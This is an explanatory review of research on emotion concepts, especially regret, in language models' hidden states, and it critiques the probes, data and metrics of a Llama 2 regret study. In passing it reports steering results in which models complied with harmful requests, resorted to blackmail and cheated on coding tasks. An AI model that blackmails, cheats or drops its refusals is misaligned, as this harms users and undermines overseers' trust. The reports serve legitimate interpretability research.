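# Regret and Related Emotion Concepts in the Hidden States of Language Models: Evidence and Caveats

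## Regret, hidden states and what "representing" can mean

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, learn to continue text. When a user shows an assistant that an earlier answer was wrong, it usually apologises and sometimes writes that it regrets the answer. Researchers who study this want to know whether anything in the network's internal numbers corresponds to regret at that moment. In the one study devoted to the question, *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025) staged such exchanges with Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and searched the models' internals for signs of regret.

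The sentence "I regret my earlier answer" is, by itself, little evidence of why a network produced it. The network could write it because the user's question contained the word "regret", or because people write such things after a mistake and the network was trained on their writing. It may also have computed that a better answer was available, in a way that affects what it does next. Distinguishing these explanations requires a definition of regret and a way to examine the network's internal states.

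### Regret in psychology

Cui and colleagues describe regret as an emotional response "rooted in the cognitive appraisal of unchosen alternatives". They cite a 1987 article by the psychologist Janet Landman and Gilovich and Medvec's *The Experience of Regret* (1995). On this description, a person who regrets a choice believes that another option they could have chosen would have turned out better. In economics, Bell's 1982 article *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* starts from the same situation, in which someone makes a decision, learns the outcomes, and discovers that a different option would have been preferable.

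Landman's own definition adds an unpleasant feeling to the comparison. In her book *Regret* (1993), as Kirkus Reviews quotes it, she calls regret "a more or less painful cognitive and emotive state of feeling sorry" for such things as losses and mistakes. A network could plausibly carry out the comparison, but whether it could feel anything unpleasant is a much harder question, which the experiments on language models don't measure.

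Regret also covers more than being caught in an error. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, used telephone surveys, questionnaires and interviews, and found that people's biggest regrets tend to concern things they failed to do. Their 1995 review found that actions produce more regret in the short term, but inactions produce more in the long run. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, does not require that the person did anything wrong, and treats regret as discomfort at how things are or will be when they seem worse than some possible alternative. The chatbot's case is narrower. It involves a recent action, a plain factual error and someone pointing the error out, and a signal inside the model could track any of these without tracking regret.

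(In learning theory "regret" is also a performance measure, the gap between what an algorithm earned and what the best choice would have earned, which has nothing to do with the emotion.)

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the regret study, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token, while the largest, Llama-2-70B, has 80 layers and keeps 8,192. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in the newer and smaller Llama-3.2-3B, counts 29 levels in that model, one for the starting list and one for each of the 28 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

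A layer adds to the list and does not replace it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both read the current list and add their output to it:

list after the layer = list before + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state, or activation, is the value of the sum for one token after one layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind emotional text, records the sum after each of a layer's two additions. It notes that model software usually returns the second value as "hidden states".

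A statement about a hidden state must therefore specify a token and a layer. The hidden state at the word "regret" in a chatbot's apology contains information about the word itself and whatever attention has carried over from the question, the false answer and the correction. This mixture causes much of the difficulty in this field.

Strictly, a "neuron" is a unit inside the feed-forward part of a layer, but Cui and colleagues use the word for a single coordinate of the hidden state, one of its 4,096 numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the residual stream and the neuron as separate objects of study. The distinction matters because a feed-forward unit applies its own nonlinear function, which gives some reason to expect it to have a distinct role. That reason doesn't apply to a coordinate of the residual stream, since the layers could store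 the same information just as well along axes rotated by any angle.

### Directions, probes, steering and ablation

For that reason, researchers mostly look for directions, which can span many coordinates. An emotion vector is a direction associated with an emotion word. To measure how much of a direction a hidden state contains, researchers project the state onto the direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Here is the calculation with three numbers instead of 4,096.

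- Hidden state: h = (2, −1, 3)
- Direction, of length 1: v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- Projection: 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

Suppose v is meant to be the direction for regret. A projection of 3.6 is only meaningful when compared with the projections of other texts. If neutral text gives 0.5, then 3.6 is high. But if every apology gives 3.6, whether or not it expresses regret, then v is a direction for apologies.

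The simplest way to find a direction is to average the hidden states of examples that have some property, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from hidden states. The simplest probes learn one weight per coordinate, so the weights form a direction. A probe that does well on new examples shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

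Researchers try to find that out with steering and ablation. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Adding 2v to the example gives (3.2, −1, 4.6), whose projection is 5.6. If the model's output then shifts in the expected way, the direction is sufficient to influence the behaviour. Ablation removes the component along v. Subtracting 3.6v from the example gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12), whose projection is zero. If the behaviour then disappears, the model apparently needed the direction.

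Both tests are easy to over-interpret. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an ablation at all 80 layers of a model, because a later layer can write the component back after an earlier one has lost it. As a control, the experimenters also removed a random direction, which changed the text of 42 out of 50 completions in one run but left the behaviour under study intact. A change in the text is therefore weak evidence unless the intervention has a larger effect than removing a random direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that deleting the direction a probe used may leave the same information readable along other directions. An easy check is to train a new probe on the ablated states and see whether it still succeeds.

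### The precursors of 2023

Two papers from October 2023 applied these tools to text about feelings. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, small open models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five results largely agreed. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random direction. On real film reviews, ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

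The direction also responded to context. In a phrase like "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" registered as negative in the early layers and as positive a few layers later, once the model had processed the negation. If the direction had only detected negative words, "doubt" would have stayed negative.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-Chat-13B more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without words that would reveal the emotion. Hidden states for the six emotions separated into clusters over successive layers. Adding the happiness direction raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, while adding sadness left it at zero. The researchers interpret such shifts as showing that the model tracks its own emotional responses. That seems too strong, because the effect of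 an injected vector is weak evidence of what the model tracks without intervention. They are more careful about experience and do not claim that the model has emotions as humans do.

The same paper contains a warning about probes. Among several directions for "utility", meaning how pleasant a situation is, the one from logistic regression classified best, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

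Researchers have since studied larger models and effects on behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived vectors for 171 emotion words, including "regretful" and "remorseful", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the same ordering from unpleasant to pleasant in two small open models, but have not yet tested whether it affects their behaviour. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the way a text uses sentiment adds structure that the single sentiment direction misses.

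### Five claims

"The model represents regret" can mean at least five things:

1. The model encodes the word "regret" where the word occurs.
2. It encodes the concept in text that it reads, even where the word is missing.
3. It attributes regret to a particular character, such as the user, someone in a story, or the Assistant (the character that a chat model learns to play when it answers).
4. A regret-like state shapes the Assistant's own behaviour.
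5. The model feels regret.

Evidence that the model encodes the word "regret" is easy to get. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a method that works for nouns in general. It prompts the model to "tell me something about" the noun, takes the hidden state at that noun, and subtracts the average over many nouns. The same method could be used for "regret" or "radish". An accurate probe at the word "regret" may therefore show only that the model distinguishes that word from others. This matters for the Llama 2 study because Cui and colleagues took their regret examples from that token.

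To show that a model encodes the concept, researchers need text that conveys regret without naming it, or pairs of texts with nearly the same wording but different meanings. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the projection onto the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose. A version for regret might have two travellers who each gave up a seat on an earlier flight. One learns that the flight landed on time, the other that the airline cancelled it, and only the first has much to regret. Results for other emotions are encouraging. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that simple probes detect emotion in hidden states with high accuracy, often best in the middle layers, but it covers six basic emotions that do not include regret, so its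 results may not apply here.

Testing whether a model attributes regret to a particular character requires a passage in which at least two characters feel differently. If one is sorry and the other cheerful, a general signal for "there is regret in this passage" does not identify which one is sorry. Sofroniew and colleagues built 16 scenarios with two people in different emotional states, and found that when the text referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. They found no emotion representation reserved for the Assistant. A high reading for regret in the middle of a chat could therefore reflect the user's regret rather than the Assistant's.

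To test whether a regret state influences the Assistant's own behaviour, researchers have to change the supposed state while the Assistant is answering, not just read it. They also have to measure something other than how often it writes "regret", since changing a direction tied to the word would affect that too. Better measures would be whether it rechecks its next answer, or accepts a user's correction too easily when the correction is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues' work on desperation is a good example of this kind of evidence. In one test scenario, steering towards the "desperate" vector raised the rate at which Claude resorted to blackmail from 22% to 72%. On a programming task, the same steering made it cheat more often, with no visible sign of desperation in what it wrote. A model's text therefore may not reflect the states that influence its behaviour, and a model that writes about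 regret at length may have no such state active.

None of these methods can show that the model feels regret. A probe yields an accuracy score, and steering or ablation yields a change in output. A network that felt regret and one that only computed with the concept could produce the same results in all these tests. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore use "functional emotions" to mean emotion-like expression and behaviour driven by internal emotion concepts, and they state that these do not imply any subjective experience.

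## Eliciting regret and recording hidden states

To study regret in hidden states, researchers first need text in which a model expresses it, and no existing dataset supplied that. Cui and colleagues therefore elicited it by misleading the model, hinting that something was wrong, and then showing it the truth. This procedure produces many sentences containing "regret", but the examples with regret also differ from those without it in several other ways. The most serious difference is the presence of the word itself.

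### Three answers to one question

The procedure starts with 1,356 questions from a dataset that Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to study how models react when evidence conflicts with what they have learned. OpenAI's GPT-4 strengthened the fake evidence for each question, with instructions to make it support the opposite of the true answer and still sound plausible.

Here is how one question could pass through the three stages. The question, evidence and answers are invented, but the quoted prompts are real.

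Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" In the first stage, Llama 2 receives the question with a fake report that the government has moved to Sydney, and it answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

GPT-4 is then given the true answer and both pieces of evidence, and writes a hint. The hint must not reveal the answer or openly contradict the fake evidence, and should preferably be indirect or metaphorical. For example, GPT-4 might write that the tallest tree in a forest is not always where the owls meet. Llama 2 gets the question, its first answer and this hint, followed by "Do you regret your previous answer?" It could easily reply, "No, I do not regret my previous answer." Cui and colleagues report only limited regret at this stage, which is unsurprising because such a hint gives the model little information.

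The third prompt adds the second answer and the true evidence, such as the fact that Parliament has met in Canberra since 1927. This is followed by the question "Which previous answer do you regret?" and a request for a final answer. Llama 2 writes, "I regret my initial answer. The capital is Canberra." Most of the explicit regret in the dataset comes from this stage.

Both later prompts therefore contain the word "regret", and the third presupposes that there is something to regret. A model that reuses the wording of the question will produce the sentence the researchers are looking for. The wording of the first prompt is unknown, because the appendix reprints the third prompt under the heading for the initial answer. The first prompt probably didn't mention regret, since the model had not yet answered anything.

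The later templates also leave out the fake evidence. By the third stage, the prompt includes Llama 2's initial answer, Sydney, but not the reason for it. The prompt would be the same if the researchers had attributed "Sydney" to a model that never said it. So the setup tests how the model responds to a description of its own mistake, which may differ from how it responds to having made one.

### From sentences to a probe

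To build the probe's dataset, Cui and colleagues found each place where the token "regret" occurs in a second or third answer, and saved the hidden state there as a positive example (label 1). In symbols:

positive examples = { h(aᵢ, p) : p is a position of "regret" in answer aᵢ, with i = 2 or 3 }

Here h(aᵢ, p) is the hidden state at position p in the layer under study. The negative examples (label 0) are hidden states from "equivalent positions" in the first answer. The paper doesn't define "equivalent", but the simplest reading is the same position counted from the start. In the invented example, "regret" is the second word of the third answer, so its counterpart would be the second word of the first answer, "capital".

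The probe is a small neural network with two layers:

f(z) = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

For Llama-2-7B, the matrix W₁ mixes the 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state z into 4,096 new values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. W₂ turns the result into two scores, which softmax converts into probabilities for "regret" and "no regret". During training, the researchers randomly switched off a fifth of the intermediate values, a standard way to discourage memorisation.

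This probe is flexible, with about 16.8 million weights in W₁ alone, while 1,356 questions probably yield no more than a few thousand examples. Unlike a linear probe, it also doesn't give researchers a single direction they could later add or remove.

Cui and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the examples, drawing equally from both classes, and tested it on the other 30%. They ran each experiment five times, and accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. Even after they disabled randomly chosen coordinates, the last-layer probe correctly classified 98.2% of test examples for the 7B model, 97.3% for the 13B model and 99.7% for the 70B model.

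A held-out test set protects against memorising individual examples, but it does little against shortcuts. The test examples came from the same prompts and labelling rule as the training examples, so a shortcut that works on one set works on the other. The paper also describes splitting the data by sample, not by question, so the second answer to a question could be in the training set and the third in the test set.

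Sofroniew and colleagues found a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained a probe on several kinds of generated dialogue to identify which of 15 emotions was the speaker's underlying one. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was between 71% and 83% in four of five conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little discernible emotion. They suspected that the probe had overfit to quirks of its training data. Cui and colleagues report no comparable check on outside text.

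### What a word detector would score

A rule could check only whether the current token is "regret". The table applies this rule to the invented example.

| Answer | Token read | Label | Is the token "regret"? | Does the answer express regret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | "capital" | 0 | No | No |
| "No, I do not regret my previous answer." | "regret" | 1 | Yes | No |
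| "I regret my initial answer. The capital is Canberra." | "regret" | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The rule labels all three correctly. A perfect detector of regret would get only two right, because the labelling formula counts "I do not regret" as a positive. On the full dataset, the rule would fail only if a first answer contained "regret" at the chosen position, which should almost never happen. It would therefore match or beat the probe's accuracy of 97% to 99.7%. Because of this lexical confound, high accuracy on these data can't show that the probe found the concept of regret.

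The treatment of negation also conflicts with the paper's definition, under which regret occurs when an answer "acknowledges regret" for the first answer. It is unclear how often Llama 2 denied regret, but it probably did so sometimes, since the second prompt invites a yes-or-no answer. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they didn't, early layers responded similarly to the emotion word in both cases, but in late layers the response to the negated version fell to near zero. If Llama 2 processes negation similarly, the positive class mixes two different states.

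The formula also misses regret expressed without the word "regret". An answer such as "I was wrong, and I should have checked" contributes no positive example.

Removing the word would leave other differences between the classes. Positive examples come from prompts that ask about regret, describe an earlier answer, and contain a hint or a correction. Negative examples come from a first answer to a question with fake evidence attached. Since attention carries information forward from the prompt, a probe could use any of these differences at almost any token in the answer. For example, it could learn to detect whether an answer comes from the third stage of the procedure.

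Such shortcuts are a known problem with probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were nearly perfect on data similar to their training data but relied on trigger words and phrasing. They also found that classifiers using simple word counts did about as well.

### The defence of reading at the word

Cui and colleagues anticipate this criticism in an appendix. Their main reply is that the hidden state at "regret" also carries the history of the exchange, since the model computes the state at position t from all the tokens up to that point:

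h(t) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

They also argue that researchers need a fixed place to look, since a regret signal could otherwise be anywhere in the answer. They cite earlier work that reads factual knowledge at the last token of a subject's name.

The first argument is correct about what the hidden state can contain, but it doesn't establish what the probe used. The last token in the formula, xₜ, is "regret" in every positive example and almost never in a negative one. The probe is trained to separate the classes, and the word alone is enough to do that. The history of the exchange may well be present in the same 4,096 numbers without affecting the probe's output.

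The argument also applies to every later token. The full stop after "I regret my initial answer" follows the same exchange, so its hidden state can carry the same history. This seems like a good reason to read the hidden state there instead, since both classes would then share the same token.

The comparison with factual recall supports the need for an anchor less than it seems to. Every example in a factual recall study has a subject, so researchers can read the hidden states at the same kind of position in each one, but in the regret study only one class of examples has the anchor.

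Better anchors are available. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) studies moments when a model starts to reconsider its reasoning, often with the word "wait". It compares hidden states from just before that word with states that don't lead to reflection, controlling for the form of the token. A version for regret could read the token before "regret", although that state might still mostly encode that "regret" is a likely next word. Sofroniew and colleagues often read the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", which is the same in every conversation and comes before the model has written anything.

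Cui and colleagues add that their intervention results support the method, because overwriting certain groups of coordinates makes the probe fail. But those experiments use the same probe and labels for scoring. A probe that only detected the word would also fail after losing the coordinates it relied on.

The researchers acknowledge that their method covers only overt expressions of regret. That limit is fair, but a more basic problem is that the data can't separate even overt regret from the word "regret".

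### Stimuli without the emotion word

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word "or any direct synonyms of it", and to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. They then averaged hidden states over these stories to obtain their emotion vectors.

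In one of the stories for "guilty", a man had promised to look after a tree that he planted with a friend who later died. He stayed away after the death because going back hurt too much, and then he learns that developers have bought the land. "One visit a year, that's all it would have taken," he thinks. The story never names his emotion, and it could just as well illustrate regret over something he failed to do. Forbidding the emotion word removes one confound, but the label is then accurate only to the extent that the story conveys the intended emotion.

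Did Claude follow the instruction? Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of the same size with the same prompt and read 300 of the stories. None contained its own emotion word or an obvious variant, and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. (Hollowell was the only reader.)

He then derived vectors from the new stories for Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, and looked for the natural documents that activated each vector most. Of these documents, 148 contained the vector's emotion word, but activation peaked on that word in only nine. This is decent evidence that the vectors aren't just word detectors, but it is weakened by the fact that over half of the vectors peaked on numerals, punctuation, function words or blank space, which makes the location of a peak a noisy guide to what a vector represents.

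The stories do not come in matched pairs, which is the main advantage of a set of test texts that Keeman (2026) released in *AIPsy-Affect*. It has 480 items, all written by Keeman, a clinical psychologist:

- 192 short scenes that evoke one of eight strong emotions without naming it
- 192 neutral scenes, each matched to one of the emotional scenes
- 48 scenes of moderate intensity
- 48 vivid descriptions with no emotional content, such as a lathe cutting brass

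The eight emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each appears in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure, so that a probe that detects the situation isn't mistaken for one that detects the emotion. The ban on naming the emotion covers synonyms, related forms and phrases such as "lost his temper".

In one of the rage scenes, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. The balance is zero, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by four percent, and the brother co-signed the account when they opened it. Both scenes have the same people, papers and phone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

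Keeman checked the texts with standard language tools. A small emotion classifier rated the emotional scenes as more emotional than the neutral ones, with average probabilities of 0.44 and 0.24. But it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of ordinary texts that contain emotion words. It mostly chose disgust, whatever the actual emotion. These numbers describe the texts and one small classifier, and don't directly measure the hidden states of larger models.

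For those, an earlier study, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), used a smaller version of the set. Keeman trained linear probes on six Llama and Gemma models, using 96 emotional scenes and 96 matched neutral ones. He measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | about 1.000 |
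| Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Which of eight emotions, no emotion words | 0.933 to 0.989 |
| Trained with emotion words, tested without | 0.809 to 0.943 |
| Trained without emotion words, tested with | 0.924 to 0.961 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to regret. In every model, probes trained on texts with emotion words did worse on texts without them than the reverse, probably because they had learned to rely partly on the words. A probe trained only at the token "regret" is even more likely to do this. But a score of 0.809 is still well above chance, so the probes trained on texts with emotion words had also learned something besides the words.

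The perfect score in the first row needs more caution. Keeman tested whether the probe was merely detecting vivid writing by giving it 24 vivid but unemotional texts, and it classified none of them as emotional. The probe could still be detecting ordinary words associated with bad events. In the larger set, a tool that adds up the sentiment of individual words also scored the emotional and neutral scenes differently, because of words such as "died" and "wrong". The probes reached their top score within the first 9% to 38% of the layers, which is as consistent with a simple difference in vocabulary as with early detection of emotion.

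*AIPsy-Affect* also mistakenly lists Anthropic's stories among the datasets that name the target emotion, although Anthropic's prompt said not to name it. Neither version of Keeman's set covers regret, so it can't directly replace the missing data, but its method would be quite easy to apply to pairs like the two travellers who gave up their seats.

### The missing controls

Four controls would do much to separate the word "regret" from the concept in the regret study. The examples are invented, and the last two columns show the expected results for a probe that detects the word and for one that detects the Assistant's regret.

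| Control | Example | Word probe | Regret probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word without regret | The Assistant explains that "regret" comes from Old French | High | Low |
| Regret without the word | "I should have checked. It was Canberra all along." | Low | High |
| Another person's regret | "You regret selling the house, so let's look at your options." | High | Low |
| Matched prompts | The same evidence after a right or a wrong first answer | No difference | Higher after the wrong answer |

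For the first control, Cui and colleagues could run their existing probe, without retraining, on dictionary entries, song titles and denials of regret, and measure how often it classifies them as regret. If it nearly always does, it is detecting the word rather than the emotion. For the second, they would have to read the hidden states at a token that all the texts share, such as the final full stop. The third would also need versions without the word, since otherwise a probe could pass by learning to accept "I regret" and reject "you regret".

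Matched prompts take more work, but they address the differences in both wording and stage. Every prompt would describe an earlier answer, present the true evidence, and ask for a final answer without mentioning regret. The prompts would differ only in whether the earlier answer was "Sydney" or "Canberra". To stop the probe from learning that "Sydney" means a mistake, the researchers could add a question about Australia's largest city, for which Sydney is right and Canberra is wrong. They would record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

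A probe that passed this test on new questions would show that the model represents a conflict between its earlier answer and the evidence. Simple error detection without regret could explain that result, but the presence of the word "regret" couldn't. The test would also need only modest compute, since extracting the original hidden states took about 10 GPU hours for the 7B model and 24 for the 70B model.

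## The search for a regret layer and regret neurons

Cui and colleagues looked for the layer that isolates regret most cleanly and the coordinates in that layer that carry it. They introduced the Supervised Compression-Decoupling Index (S-CDI) to select a layer, the Regret Dominance Score (RDS) to sort the layer's coordinates into groups, and the Group Impact Coefficient (GIC) to measure how much the probe's accuracy falls when they overwrite some of the groups. They concluded that regret has a "compositional architecture", in which specialised regret neurons work together with general-purpose ones.

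All three scores use the hidden states collected at the word "regret", so at best they locate whatever distinguishes that word from the tokens of a first answer. The scores also have problems that better data wouldn't fix.

### Choosing a layer with S-CDI

S-CDI builds on the "information bottleneck", the idea that a good representation discards redundant detail and keeps what the task requires. It multiplies a compression term, CDI, by a term for how well the two classes separate:

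CDI = redundancy × similarity

S-CDI = CDI × compactness / (1 − entanglement)

The four ingredients are:

- **Redundancy**: how strongly pairs of coordinates rise and fall together, on average, across the examples.
- **Similarity**: the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between randomly chosen examples. (The printed formula doubles this average, which doesn't affect the ranking of layers.)
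- **Compactness**: the average cosine similarity between examples of the same class.
- **Entanglement**: the average cosine similarity between regret and non-regret examples.

Lower S-CDI values are supposed to be better, and the researchers chose the layer with the lowest one. But S-CDI rises with compactness, which measures how alike the examples within each class are and which the paper treats as desirable. Suppose a layer has redundancy 0.2 and similarity 0.1, so its CDI is 0.02. With compactness 0.6 and entanglement 0.4, its S-CDI is 0.02 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.02. If only compactness changes, rising to 0.9, S-CDI rises to 0.03.

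The problem is larger when one layer has clear classes and another has none. In this invented comparison, both layers have the same CDI.

| Layer | Compactness | Entanglement | Compactness / (1 − entanglement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear classes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| No class structure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

S-CDI would favour the layer with no class structure by a factor of nine. In practice, CDI would probably widen the gap. If many coordinates track the class, they rise and fall together, which increases redundancy. About half of all random pairs also come from the same class, which increases similarity. Only entanglement pushes the score in the intended direction. Replacing the ratio with (1 − compactness) / (1 − entanglement) would reverse the two results in the table. The researchers' code may differ from the printed formula, but as printed, a low S-CDI is not evidence that a layer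 separates regret from anything.

### S-CDI against accuracy

A flawed score could still happen to pick good layers, so it is worth comparing it with the probe's accuracy. Cui and colleagues report both for selected layers, and measure accuracy after overwriting randomly chosen coordinates, as a test of robustness. These are some of their results:

| Model | Layer | S-CDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
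| 7B | 1 | 0.062 | 42.4% |
| 7B | 8 | 0.012 | 97.8% |
| 7B | 24 | 0.019 | 98.1% |
| 7B | 32 (last) | 0.011 | 98.2% |
| 13B | 4 | 0.041 | 52.2% |
| 13B | 6 | 0.030 | 94.4% |
| 13B | 14 | 0.025 | 96.9% |
| 13B | 35 | 0.031 | 97.3% |
| 13B | 40 (last) | 0.018 | 97.3% |
| 70B | 1 | 0.178 | 49.3% |
| 70B | 6 | 0.042 | 99.5% |
| 70B | 75 | 0.029 | 99.7% |
| 70B | 80 (last) | 0.013 | 99.7% |

The best evidence for the S-CDI score is its relationship to accuracy. The last layer has the lowest S-CDI in every model, and no other layer has higher accuracy. The layers with the highest S-CDI also have the lowest accuracy.

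Between those extremes, S-CDI and probe accuracy are only weakly related. In the 13B model, layer 35 has a worse S-CDI than layers 6 and 14 but a higher accuracy than either. In the 70B model, S-CDI falls by more than two thirds between layers 6 and 80, while accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points. The abstract states that choosing a layer by S-CDI "significantly enhanced performance" of the probe. But in the 7B model, the chosen layer is only 0.1 points more accurate than layer 24, and in the two larger models it ties with several others. Since accuracy varied by up to half a point between runs, these results give no reason to prefer the last layer.

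The very low accuracies in the early layers need a different explanation from the paper's, which is that regret is still entangled with other information. In layer 1 of the 7B model, the probe found 100% of the regret examples and correctly rejected 0% of the others. It answered "regret" every time, so its accuracy of 42.4% is roughly the share of regret examples in the test set. In layer 4 of the 13B model and layer 1 of the 70B model, it always answered "no regret".

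Yet a probe trained to recognise the word "regret" should do well at layer 1, because the hidden state there is still close to the token's starting list of numbers. The overwriting more likely caused the collapse. The researchers overwrite coordinates with −1 elsewhere, and they presumably did so here too. Each layer adds to the running sum, so values in early layers are probably small, and −1 would disturb the hidden state much more there than in later layers. The probe's accuracy on unaltered hidden states from these layers would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

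### The M-shaped pattern

Cui and colleagues found that, from the lowest layer to the highest, S-CDI rises, falls, rises again near the top, and drops at the last layer. They call this an "M-shaped decoupling pattern" and interpret it as the network alternately mixing regret with other information and separating it out. To explain the second rise, they cite earlier work in which attention output looked chaotic in the upper layers and orderly at the end. On their account, attention gathers context in the upper layers and finishes by the last one.

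The published values show the second rise and the final drop. For the 7B model, S-CDI goes from 0.012 at layer 8 to 0.019 at layer 24 and back to 0.011 at layer 32. The first rise is harder to find. The 70B model's S-CDI is already 0.178 at layer 1, and the highest value marked on the plot is 0.179. It also rises more than once in the upper layers, from 0.019 at layer 45 to 0.026 at layer 55, then from 0.021 at layer 60 to 0.029 at layer 65.

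The S-CDI curve may have nothing to do with regret. CDI doesn't use the labels, so a general change in how similar or redundant the hidden states are would affect S-CDI for any pair of classes. The researchers could check this by shuffling the labels, or by comparing another word, such as "capital", with its surrounding text. If the M shape remains, it is a general property of Llama 2. The probe's accuracy also shows no alternation, staying between 99.5% and 99.7% from layer 6 to layer 80 of the 70B model.

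In an appendix, the researchers suggest that the M-shaped curve, wrapped around an axis, forms a helix like those in biological molecules, and that this might reflect a fundamental law of information processing. They call the idea bold and admit that it lacks sufficient evidence. It hardly qualifies as a hypothesis, because the helix results from their decision to wrap a curve with two peaks around an axis.

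### Sorting coordinates with RDS

Having settled on the last layer, Cui and colleagues sorted its coordinates (their "neurons") into regret, non-regret and dual groups. For each coordinate, RDS takes its value r in a regret example and its value n in a non-regret example, and averages a ratio over all such pairs:

RDS = average of r / (r + n)

If both values are positive, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means that the coordinate is equally active in both examples. But hidden-state coordinates can also be negative, and then the ratio can fall outside this range and is hard to interpret.

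| r (regret) | n (non-regret) | r / (r + n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| 0.30 | −0.29 | 30 |
| 0.30 | −0.31 | −30 |

A coordinate that is lower for regret (−0.30 against −0.10) gets the same 0.75 as one that is higher. A coordinate that is clearly higher for regret (0.10 against −0.30) gets a negative ratio, which counts towards the non-regret group. The worst problem occurs when the two values nearly cancel, because the ratio becomes very large and a change of 0.02 in one value can move it from 30 to −30. One such pair among 1,000 could noticeably shift a coordinate's average, and closer cancellations produce far larger ratios.

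The groups depend on how far a coordinate's RDS lies from the mean μ of all coordinates, measured in standard deviations σ:

- regret: RDS above μ + τσ
- non-regret: RDS below μ − τσ
- dual: everything in between

The researchers set the threshold τ separately for each model. If μ were 0.5 and σ were 2, a τ of 0.05 would put the boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6. The next table gives the group sizes and the share of coordinates that would fall in the dual group if the scores followed a normal distribution.

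| Model | τ | Regret | Non-regret | Dual | Dual share | Dual share for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.05 | 883 | 1,137 | 2,076 | 51% | 4% |
| 13B | 0.02 | 1,427 | 377 | 3,316 | 65% | 1.6% |
| 70B | 0.03 | 557 | 303 | 7,332 | 90% | 2.4% |

Half of the 7B model's coordinates score within a twentieth of a standard deviation of the mean, which is a very narrow band. In the 70B model, nine tenths fall within an even narrower one. This is probably because a few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation, and division by nearly zero would produce such scores. Cui and colleagues don't publish the distribution of the scores, so this is an inference from the group sizes, which are hard to explain otherwise.

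If so, the group a neuron falls into depends partly on chance cancellation, and so does the finding that some middle layers contain several times as many regret neurons as higher layers. A few extreme scores in a layer would widen its dual band and shrink its regret group, even if the layer encoded regret just as well.

### Where the ratio came from

The researchers adapted RDS from a score that Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*. The original score sorts the features of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, into those dominated by images, those dominated by text, and those shared by both. Its formula has the same ratio without absolute values, so it only makes sense for non-negative values. Yan, Cui and colleagues applied it to features that a special training method had made non-negative, where it works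 well, but also to ordinary CLIP features, which can be negative.

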